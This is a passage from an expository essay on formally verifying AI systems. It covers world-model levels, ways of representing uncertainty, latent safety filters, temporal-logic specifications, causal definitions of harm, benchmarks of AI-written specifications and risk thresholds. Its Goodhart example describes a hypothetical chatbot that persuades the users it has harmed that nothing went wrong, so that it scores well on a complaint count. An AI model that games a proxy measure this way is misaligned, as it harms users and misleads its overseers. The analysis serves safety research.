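| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a network that generates the camera images that would follow if the car braked |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal theories, tested against human theories | a system that proposes how rain, tyres and speed affect braking, and gives due weight to the textbook formula |
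| 3 | Causal theories that human experts have fully audited | the same theories after brake engineers have checked every one |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law | a braking model proved to allow everything that mechanics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | a proof that the software never sends "brake" and "accelerate" together |

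Level 5 is the strongest because its guarantees hold in every conceivable world, so nothing about the world can falsify them. But this limits them to properties of the system's own outputs, which covers very little. They can't include "the car never hits the wall", for example, because in some conceivable world the brakes fail.

Level 4 is the most ambitious level at which a guarantee can still be stated in terms of harm. Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its best theories are accurate enough in known domains, provided that the specification also requires the system to stay within those domains. The computation required would be immense, so they suggest layering approximate models, as science does when it describes a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

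They also say models written by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because by their own definitions a hand-written model that experts have audited but nobody has derived from physics belongs at level 3.

When the surroundings are too complex to describe by hand, a language model could write the world model as a program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes the program in a language that existing verification tools can read, a verifier reports inconsistencies, and the language model revises the program. The verifier can establish that the program is consistent and satisfies the specification, but not that it describes the warehouse, so the loop also has to collect new observations after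 each round.

One guarantee can draw on several levels, with a strong model for the sensors, say, and a weaker one for the people nearby.

### Three ways to represent ignorance

An engineer who doesn't know exactly how hard the car will brake can put that ignorance into the model in three ways.

She can use probabilities. If braking is equally likely to take any value between 5 and 8 m/s², and she accepts a 5 per cent risk of a crash, the boundary is at about 39 metres. This answer depends on the distribution, which might describe a whole fleet correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular car. A car with worn brakes that always deliver 5.1 m/s² will crash every time from 39 metres, although the chance in the model is about 4 per cent.

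She can use *nondeterminism*, as the lift's model did for the passengers' choices, and list the possible values without saying how likely they are. If braking lies between 5 and 8 m/s², the worst case is 5, so the sound boundary is 400/10 = 40 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour, because a set of possible behaviours is easier to understand than a precise model of a person.

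The third way is to use a set of probability distributions. The set represents *Knightian uncertainty*, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk because its odds are unknown. A common way to express it is an *interval Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process gives one probability for each possible next state after each action. The interval version gives a lowest and a highest probability, and the true probability may lie anywhere between them, as long as the probabilities of all the possible next states add up to one.

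Suppose, with invented figures, that each hard stop has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Distance that is always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal braking, 5 to 8 m/s² | 0.99 | 1 | 40 m |
| weak braking, 4 to 5 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 | 50 m |
| no braking | 0 | 0.00001 | none |

To find the worst case, the verifier first gives every outcome its lowest probability. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and raising each to its maximum before moving to the next. Here it gives 0.00001 to no braking, 0.001 to weak braking and the remaining 0.99899 to normal braking. The chance of a crash is therefore at most 1 in 100,000 from 50 metres or more, and at most about 1 in 1,000 between 40 and 50 metres. Below 40 metres the model gives no useful limit, because even normal braking may not prevent a crash.

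For longer courses of events, the verifier works backwards as before, but at each step it takes the best action against the worst permitted distribution:

> *V*(*s*) = min over actions *u* of max over permitted *P* of Σ *P*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′)

*V*(*s*) is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set from state *s*, and it equals 1 for states already in that set. The calculation reduces to the ordinary one with probabilities when every interval is a single number, and to pure nondeterminism when every interval runs from 0 to 1.

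One way to obtain the intervals is safe policy improvement, which Delgrange describes. It keeps every model consistent with the data collected so far and accepts a new policy only if the policy is certified as an improvement under all of them. This avoids relying on a guess about which model is right, but it needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general settings. It also compares the new policy with the old one, so if the old policy was dangerous, the new one may be too.

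None of these representations covers an outcome the engineer never listed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest estimating how likely the model is to be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model for *n* steps, the policy should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 10,000 steps and 37 per cent after 100,000. Guarantees over long periods therefore need an extremely reliable model, and *ε* must be estimated from judgement or data.

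### When a guarantee says nothing

A model that allows anything that might conceivably happen can make the guarantee *vacuous*, even though it looks like the safest choice. Suppose the engineer adds total brake failure to her list and sets no limit on its probability. The model now allows a crash from every state in which the car is moving towards the wall, at any distance, so all of these states are catastrophic. The verifier can prove only that the probability of a crash is at most one, which is true of any car.

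In general, adding possible behaviours to a model can enlarge its catastrophic region but never shrink it. A model that allows more behaviours is more likely to cover reality, but a verifier can prove less with it. If the engineer assumes that cars brake at exactly 8 m/s², she gets a boundary of 25 metres, which is too short for many real cars. A range of 5 to 8 m/s² gives 40 metres, which holds for any car that can brake at 5 m/s² or more. If she sets no lower limit, the result covers every car but is useless, because no distance is long enough to guarantee a stop.

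She can improve the trade-off only by learning more or by changing the car. Tests might show that total failure happens at most once in 100,000 stops, which gives the useful limits in the table above. A second, independent brake might rule out total failure. She can also add detail to the model. If braking on ice can drop to 2 m/s², the boundary for all conditions is 100 metres. If the model records the road surface, the boundary can be 100 metres on ice and 40 on a dry road, provided the car can reliably tell the difference.

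### What learned models recover

A learned network can serve as the simpler model in a sound abstraction only if its internal (latent) states correspond to real quantities. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved the first theorem about when JEPA-style networks learn such states. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video, and pushes the latent states of each pair close together. It also pushes the latent states as a whole to follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, which keeps the network from giving every observation the same latent state.

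The theorem assumes that the real variables *z* are independent and follow bell curves, and that they change between observations by the rule

> *z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × noise

where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the paired observations are. A camera or some other unknown process turns *z* into the data. If the training reaches its optimum, the latent state is exactly *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The reason is that any distortion makes the pairs less similar. A straight-line function of a variable keeps a correlation of *ρ* between the two observations, but a quadratic part keeps only *ρ*² and a cubic part *ρ*³. With *ρ* = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so the network does best with no distortion at all. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only the bell curve gives this result. They checked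 the proofs by computer, taking some standard lemmas as given.

They then tried the method on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints, and measured how much of the variation in the joint angles the latent states captured. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When they drew the angles from bell curves, as the theorem requires, the score reached 0.95. When they used 10,000 recorded episodes of the arm pursuing goals, the overall score never exceeded 0.5. With consecutive frames, the latent states captured almost none of the variation in one joint's angle. With frames eight steps apart, the scores for recovering the separate joints rose to about 0.8.

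Working robots produce the second kind of data, because a robot with a goal spends most of its time in a few positions. Klindt and colleagues advise collecting data by something close to a random walk, which is easy in simulation but unattractive for a real machine near people.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives a verifier only part of what it needs. The theorem concerns only the state, so the network must still learn what each action does. The version for imperfect training limits the average squared error, which can be small even when the error in some rare state is large. Because the rotation is unknown, each number in the latent state may mix several real variables, so a rule such as "the first joint stays below 90 degrees" may not correspond to any single number. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a method that recovers the variables individually. An engineer could also estimate the rotation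 from labelled examples.

Tests of complete learned models show that their accuracy can carry over poorly to new conditions. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO-WM, which predicts the output of a ready-made image network, on pushing a T-shaped block to a target. The planner succeeded 94 per cent of the time when its goals came from expert demonstrations but 12 per cent when they came from a random policy, although the physics was the same.

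A larger follow-up, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), changed one feature of the scene at a time. LeWorldModel, a JEPA-style network, succeeded in 50.8 per cent of attempts with nothing changed, 22 per cent with a new block colour and 6 per cent with a new background colour. Background colour does not affect how a block moves, so a sound model of the block could ignore it. Not every change lowered performance; PLDM, another learned model, scored about the same when the object it controlled had a different shape.

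Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors in successful and failed attempts, using 256 runs in each of four settings. The errors largely overlapped, so a low average error did not reliably identify the plans that would work. The experiments measured task success rather than safety, since a failed push causes no harm, but they are still a reason not to treat a good average score as evidence that a model can support a proof.

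### Unsafe regions inside a learned model

Some roboticists compute the catastrophic region inside a learned model anyway. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody can easily write equations for a soft bag full of sweets. They trained a network to predict latent states from camera images, and a second network to recognise the states in which sweets had already spilled. They then applied the backward calculation from the previous section to the predicted states:

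> *V*(*z*) = min { *ℓ*(*z*), max over actions of the average *V*(*z*′) }

Here *ℓ*(*z*) is negative if the second network classifies *z* as a failure. If *V*(*z*) is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. A latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, too many to compute *V* on a grid, so another network learns to approximate *V*. The resulting *latent safety filter* replaces any action that would bring *V* below a chosen threshold.

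They first tested it on a simulated car steering round an obstacle, where they could also compute the exact answer. Of 250 starting states from which the exact controller could stay safe, the filter's own policy stayed safe from 240, and a version given the car's true position stayed safe from 246. The filter wrongly classified only 0.3 per cent of all states as safe, but a sound method would make no errors of this kind.

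On the real robot, a deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of a new colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of stiffer bag holding different sweets. The network had never seen how those bags move. Nakamura and colleagues say the method lacks formal assurances because errors in the prediction, the classifier and the approximation of *V* can add up.

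A learned model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model of a car and two obstacles on data with no examples of the car entering the second obstacle. When they used the model to simulate the car entering it, the simulated car jumped out of the obstacle to a safe place. To address this, they trained several predictors and treated any situation where the predictors disagreed strongly as unsafe.

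In a simulated test of this, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41 per cent of the time without a filter, 30 per cent with the original filter and 20 per cent with the new one. But with the new filter it also left more tasks unfinished, 8 per cent instead of 1, which is the same drawback that a wider boundary has for the car's driver.

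Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement statistically so that familiar situations rarely exceed it, which limits false alarms. But a verifier needs a limit on the opposite mistake, treating an unfamiliar situation as familiar, and their calibration doesn't provide one.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that this mistake does occur. A simulated car drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors had all been trained on the same kind of data, and their predictions continued to agree until the car crashed. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. It treats every latent state within a certain distance of the next prediction as possible, increases that distance after large errors, and acts on the worst of those states.

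This effectively turns a learned predictor into a nondeterministic model, which would be sound if the real next state always fell within the allowed distance. In 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin, the filter prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter.

The theorem behind the filter is much weaker than those results. It limits how often the real state falls outside the allowed distance. With the settings used on the real arm, the limit is 45 per cent of steps plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, which comes to about 56 per cent for a ten-second run. This limit holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones used for calibration, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal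 say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

Delgrange proposes that the learned model include an error estimate for each region of states, updated as data arrive, so that a verifier could refuse to certify a plan that passes through a region with too little data. In the warehouse, the shortcut would stay uncertified until the model had enough data about the forklifts. Researchers can already measure such errors for some learned models, but according to Delgrange the current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data don't change or that the agent has explored every state, and neither assumption holds for a robot that is still learning.

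## How a catastrophe is written down as a specification

A world model lists what can happen, but someone has to state which of those things must not happen. This took one line for the braking car, whose unsafe set was "touching the wall while moving". Other requirements are harder to express as a set of bad states. "The lift answers every call" concerns the order of events, and "the risk of a crash stays below one in a million" concerns their probability. Engineers write such requirements in logics designed for the purpose.

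### "Never", "eventually" and "at most one in a million"

*Linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs in 1977, adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every moment from now on", and **F** means "at some moment from now on". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the lift's rule becomes:

> **G** ¬(doors open ∧ car moving)

"Every call is eventually answered" becomes:

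> **G** (call → **F** car arrives)

An observer can identify the moment the lift breaks the first rule, but can never observe a violation of the second, because the lift might still come. Engineers therefore often turn the second rule into another "never" requirement by adding a deadline, for example that no call goes unanswered for two minutes. Specialists in formal methods use "safety" only for "never" requirements, while Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important requirements of any kind.

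Linear temporal logic has no probabilities. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds an operator **P** that sets a limit on them. Here is one requirement in three forms, for a model that moves in steps of one second:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English | On an hour's drive, the car almost certainly won't hit the wall |
| PCTL | **P**≤0.000001 [ **F**≤3600 hit ] |
| Limit on a reachability probability | From the starting state, the largest probability the model allows of reaching the unsafe set within 3,600 steps is at most 0.000001 |

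The backward calculations in the previous two sections produce the probability in the last row, or an upper bound on it, which a verifier can compare with the limit. To make the translation, the engineer has to decide what "almost certainly" means, how long the period lasts and whether a gentle touch counts as a hit.

PCTL limits can also sit inside one another:

> **P**≥0.999 [ **G**≤3600 **P**≤0.01 [ **F**≤10 hit ] ]

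This means the car has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of spending the whole hour in states where its chance of a crash in the next ten seconds is at most one per cent. The engineer can therefore limit the time spent close to catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

A limit relative to doing nothing requires comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise, and neither logic can do this. The simplest such limit applies to the probability of harm with the system minus the probability without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 emergency patients die whether or not an AI system dispatches the ambulances. The difference is zero, so the system passes, but it may have caused ten deaths and prevented ten others. To limit the deaths it causes, the engineer has to ask whether each patient who died would have lived without it.

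Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain counterfactual questions of this sort, as well as *hyperproperties*, which are conditions on several courses of events at once. For example, a program keeps a key secret if any two runs that differ only in the key look the same to an outsider.

### How a specification differs from a reward function

AI researchers often state what they want as a reward function, a score that the system learns to maximise. If a car earns one point for every metre between it and a wall, it can always score higher by moving further away, so the best policy is to drive away for ever. If the specification is instead "stay at least one metre from the wall", the car satisfies it once it is a metre away, and driving further gains nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, which reduces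 the pressure to optimise.

Even with a bounded score, a system may still have a reason to keep raising it if it can approach the maximum without reaching it, so the engineer also has to specify what level is enough, for example with a probability limit. If the specification requires the car's risk to be at most one in a million, the controller has no reason to reduce it further once it meets that limit. If the specification required the risk to be as low as possible, the controller would have a reason to close the road to everyone else.

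This helps only partly, because a system usually has a task as well as a specification. A car rewarded for arriving early will drive as fast as the specification permits. Its behaviour will therefore tend to lie at the limit of what the specification allows, where a mistake in the wording matters most.

### Eight levels of specification

As with world models, Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give if achieved. One example they give of a requirement that is hard to formalise is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. The illustrations below apply their levels to this requirement.

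| Level | Specification | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | the developer releases it as trained |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | people read a sample of answers and rate them |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | a second model decides whether each answer breaks the rule "give no harmful advice" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | no answer gives a daily paracetamol dose above 4 grams |
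| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts | a PCTL limit on the chance of "injury", with a network deciding what counts as one |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that an AI wrote and people audited | separate audited definitions of overdose, fraud and so on |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | a complete definition of harmful advice |
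| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | the same document would serve for any other system |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for robots, drones and medical device software. Level 3 ranks above level 2, although it may cover far less. That ranking seems right when the goal is a guarantee, since an engineer can prove that a program respects a dose limit but can't prove how a black-box judge will interpret a sentence.

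The chatbot's rule needs more than level 3, because whether advice causes harm depends on the reader. "Take ibuprofen" is reasonable advice for most people with a headache and dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, and the chatbot could still satisfy the rule while giving harmful advice that it confidently believed was safe.

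### Defining harm through causes

One response is to define harm itself. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and they choose a *default* utility that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms the person if two conditions hold:

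> **H1.** The outcome's utility is below the default.
>
> **H2.** The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An event can count as having "caused" harm even if things would have gone no better without it. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without the heart attack shows no harm. Their definition lets the analyst hold fixed something that actually happened, in this case that the cannonball killed nobody. With that fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

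The main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car in its path, eight seconds away. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had carried on and 1 if he had escaped injury. The default utility is also 1. H1 and H2 both hold, so the car harmed Bob. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than the default. H2 holds because, if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the two cars never collided, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve.

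Beckers and colleagues also define *strict harm*, which adds the requirement that the alternative would not have led to something worse. Carrying on would have been worse, so the manufacturer can defend the swerve under this definition. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the analyst adds "alert the driver" to the list of actions, and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve becomes strict harm.

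Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that the definition shows where such disagreements lie without resolving them. That suits a court, but a verifier needs them resolved beforehand. Suppose someone asks the chatbot whether his chest pain can wait until morning, the chatbot says yes, and he suffers lasting heart damage. His utility is 0.2, but would have been 0.9 if he had gone to a hospital. If the default is what a good doctor would have achieved, the chatbot harmed him. If the default is what would have happened without the chatbot, and he would have waited anyway, H1 fails and there was no harm. Someone has to choose between these defaults for every kind of conversation.

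*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who prescribes the medicine that the guidelines recommend, and whose patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by definition, although the prescription plainly left the patient worse off. A default action still has some appeal for a specification, because it guarantees that at least one action is permitted.

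Both definitions require a causal model of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but they expect the models to be small enough in practice to check every possibility. That is plausible for one car and one fence, but much less so for a chatbot whose users may ask about anything and do anything with the answer.

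### Learned definitions, proxies and caution

An engineer who can't define harmful advice could train a network on examples that people have labelled and put the network into the formula, as at level 4. But the labels may fit more than one concept. If people rate each answer after reading it for thirty seconds, their ratings fit "this advice is harmful" and "this advice looks harmful after thirty seconds" equally well, and more ratings of the same kind won't distinguish them. Dalrymple and colleagues point to this problem in *reward learning*, where a system infers a reward function from human choices or behaviour. Even an infinite amount of data from most sources would fit more than one reward function, and the resulting network is hard to inspect. A proof about the chatbot would then bound how often the network classifies advice as harmful, which may differ from how often people come to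 harm.

A *proxy* replaces the concept with something easier to measure, such as complaints. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer compares three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Users harmed, per 10,000 | Share of them who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 200 | one half | 100 |
| Careful | 100 | one half | 50 |
| Reassuring | 400 | one in twenty | 20 |

The number of complaints correctly shows which of the first two chatbots is more harmful. The third gets few complaints because it convinces the people it has harmed that nothing went wrong. A specification of "at most 30 complaints per 10,000 users" therefore forbids the careful chatbot and permits the most harmful one. If few chatbots are like the third, a developer who picks one at random will rarely get one like it, but a training process that searches for low complaint numbers will tend to find one. This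 is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, particularly for a system that is good at planning. A guarantee makes the problem harder to notice, because the proof that the chatbot meets the specification would be valid even though the chatbot is harmful.

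The engineer could instead look for a condition that is stricter than necessary but sufficient for safety. For instance, researchers have proposed that an AI should have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. A cautious rule for the chatbot might allow it only to quote from leaflets that doctors have approved. This rule would make the chatbot much less useful and still not be quite sufficient, because an approved passage can be wrong for a particular reader. Even refusing every medical question might not be sufficient, because the man with chest pain would get no answer, and whether this harms him or merely fails to help him again depends on the default.

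### Specifying the whole system

A component's task may be impossible to define even when the harm that matters is easy to define, as with Seshia and colleagues' minimum distance for the whole car. A specification for the chatbot is also easier to write if it works inside a hospital, where it suggests prescriptions and a separate machine dispenses the drugs. "No patient receives more than the maximum dose, or two drugs from the list of dangerous combinations" is a level 3 specification that covers the chatbot's worst suggestions without defining bad advice.

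Larger systems need many such rules, which can conflict. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a *rulebook*, in which each rule has its own formal language and a ranking sets the rules' priority. Avoiding a collision would rank above staying in lane. A smaller core of rules would apply when the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for.

This approach works when the harm has to pass through something the engineer can describe, such as a dispensing machine or a car's wheels. A public chatbot has no such channel, because its effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is fair, but a wrong specification damages their approach more than it damages most others, because a valid proof gives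 people a reason to stop looking for faults.

### Checking a specification

No proof can show that a specification captures what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a survey of ways to turn what users want into checkable statements, argues that only the user can say what the right specification is, so all other checks are indirect. Most of the measurements so far concern short programs, whose requirements are much clearer than "no harmful advice".

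The most direct way to check a specification is to search for cases it wrongly allows or forbids. Lahiri starts from examples with known correct answers. The specification should accept each one, and should reject most of them after a tool has altered the answer. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Every element of the result had to appear in both lists, and none could appear twice. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The repair was to change "only if" to "if and only if", so that every shared element must also appear in the result. Safety specifications are prone to the same fault. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies a specification that only forbids hitting a wall, and a chatbot that never answers satisfies one that only forbids harmful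 advice.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of search to measure how often AI agents write correct specifications. Each agent had to state formally which inputs were valid and which outputs were correct for 581 programming-contest problems. The study then tested the specifications against the contests' own cases and against "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex's on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent.

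GPT-5.3 Codex scored 58 per cent, but it would have scored 77 per cent if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether its specifications wrongly forbade something. Many of its specifications therefore failed only because they allowed too much, an error that can lead a verifier to certify a faulty program. The model still wrote correct code for 153 of 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test.

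An AI that sees the program before it writes the specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs and the original requirements, without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make these programs fail verification. Each model wrote a well-formed specification that automatic tests classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. In about 7 per cent of all attempts, the faulty program passed verification, and in most of those cases the specification had copied the program's mistake. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures probably understate what the models can do.

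Hiding the program from the models makes their specifications harder to prove. On 500 correct programs, the verifier could prove 18 per cent of the specifications that the models wrote from the requirement and the code, but only 9 per cent of those they wrote from the requirement and the program's interface. The verifier needs details that the requirement doesn't contain, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop. It would be sensible to write down the properties the program must have before anyone sees it, and to add the details that help the proof afterwards.

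A second kind of check compares rival formalisations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that does something similar with programs. It generates several versions of the code, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. For the chatbot, the chest pain case gives different results depending on whether harm is defined by comparison with a good doctor or with having no chatbot. A panel could decide that case more easily than it could choose between two pages of logic. This kind of check can't reveal an omission that all the candidates share.

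Finally, people can read the specification. This is often what makes Levels 3 and 5 attractive, but the evidence on how well people understand what they read is discouraging. *STL* (2023) reports that temporal logic specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread linear temporal logic, warns that a tool will apply a property even if its author has misunderstood it. For example, an engineer who wants a car to stop for good might write **F** stopped instead of the correct formula, **F G** stopped. A car that pauses for a second and then drives into the wall satisfies **F** stopped.

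Ammann expects this work to become more important because, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The British programme therefore funds tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, so they don't have to work from the formulas alone.

### Who chooses the acceptable probability

Every PCTL limit contains a number that can't be derived from logic. Dalrymple and colleagues say this number should encode society's criteria for risk and ideally be set by collective deliberation. The criteria can be expressed as a societal risk curve, which might allow accidents that kill at least 10 people once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 1,000 people once in a million years. If a hundred similar systems are in use, each can have only about a hundredth of the allowed frequency.

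Some industries already have such numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers more often use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one company's framework and advised the company to state the probability and severity of the largest risk it would accept.

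Many developers also assess *marginal risk*, the increase over some baseline, and they choose different baselines. A limit on the increase does not limit the total if the baseline moves. Suppose each new model may add one per cent to the existing risk, and each developer includes its rivals' latest models in the baseline. After 70 releases at that limit, the risk has doubled, although every developer has complied.

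Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds of three leading developers and looked for a common minimum. For cyberattacks, they found that Google DeepMind's threshold referred to additional expected harm, OpenAI's described what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had none. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. To compare them, Anterola and colleagues convert each into expected harm per year:

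> expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI for each type of attack, and add up the differences. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If an AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the total becomes $400 million, so the AI adds $300 million. They then multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. If restricted access cuts exposure to a tenth, the AI adds $30 million.

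Anterola and colleagues calculate from their own provisional figures that, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the exposure of a model able to carry out whole cyberattacks would need to be cut to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access. They took the $1 billion from a Californian law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year. The result also depends on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that could be five times too high or two times too low. A yearly average doesn't show how large the worst event could be. An average of $30 million a year could mean steady small losses or a 3 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion, which would look very different on a societal risk curve.

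Their proposed minimum for cyberattacks is therefore based on a model's capability instead of the dollar figures. Extra safeguards would apply as soon as a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Such a trigger is easy to audit, but it determines when to take precautions, not how much risk is acceptable. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to support any number. They also note that no existing body could enforce a common minimum, since the Californian law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

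Even if people agreed on a number, they would still have to show that a system meets it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the European Union's AI Act and the Californian law call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined. Nuclear engineers' methods depend on being able to list in advance the ways a plant might fail, and nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI.

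## Proving that a system meets its specification

An engineer who trusts her world model and is satisfied with her specification still has to show that the system meets the specification in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of doing this from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Most of the levels in between use testing or statistical estimation. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure in the model. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

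### Checking every state

The most direct method is *model checking*, which Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France invented independently in the early 1980s. A model checker starts with a list of the system's possible starting states. It applies every permitted command to each state, adds any new states to the list, and repeats until no new states appear. For the lift, the final list has three states, all safe, which completes the proof. If an unsafe state does appear, the checker reports the steps that led to it from a starting state as a counterexample.

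Checking that "every call is eventually answered" requires a different search, because no single state violates it. A model with finitely many states can run for ever only by revisiting some of them, so if the lift can leave a call unanswered for ever, it can do so by repeating a loop of states. The checker therefore searches for a reachable loop on which the call stays unanswered. To check limits on probabilities, the checker uses the backward calculation from the earlier sections.

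The main obstacle is *state explosion*. Ten lifts with four states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states, and forty have about 10²⁴. A program with only 100 bytes of memory can be in 2⁸⁰⁰ states, far more than any computer could list. Model checkers therefore avoid listing states one by one where they can. They may describe a huge set of states with one short formula, or treat states as the same if they differ only in which lift is which.

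Engineers can also split the proof into parts. If the lifts don't affect one another, proving one safe proves them all safe. When components interact, they state what each component may assume about the others and what it must guarantee, then prove each component separately. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is harder for AI, since some components, such as a pedestrian recogniser, have no formal specification. They cite techniques that automatically infer the assumptions and guarantees from the specification of the whole system.

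### Enclosing everything that can happen

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no checker can list all its states. *Reachability analysis* follows whole sets of states instead. Working backwards from the unsafe set gives the catastrophic region, while working forwards from the starting states shows whether a particular controller is safe. The exact set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. This overapproximation contains every state the car can reach and possibly others.

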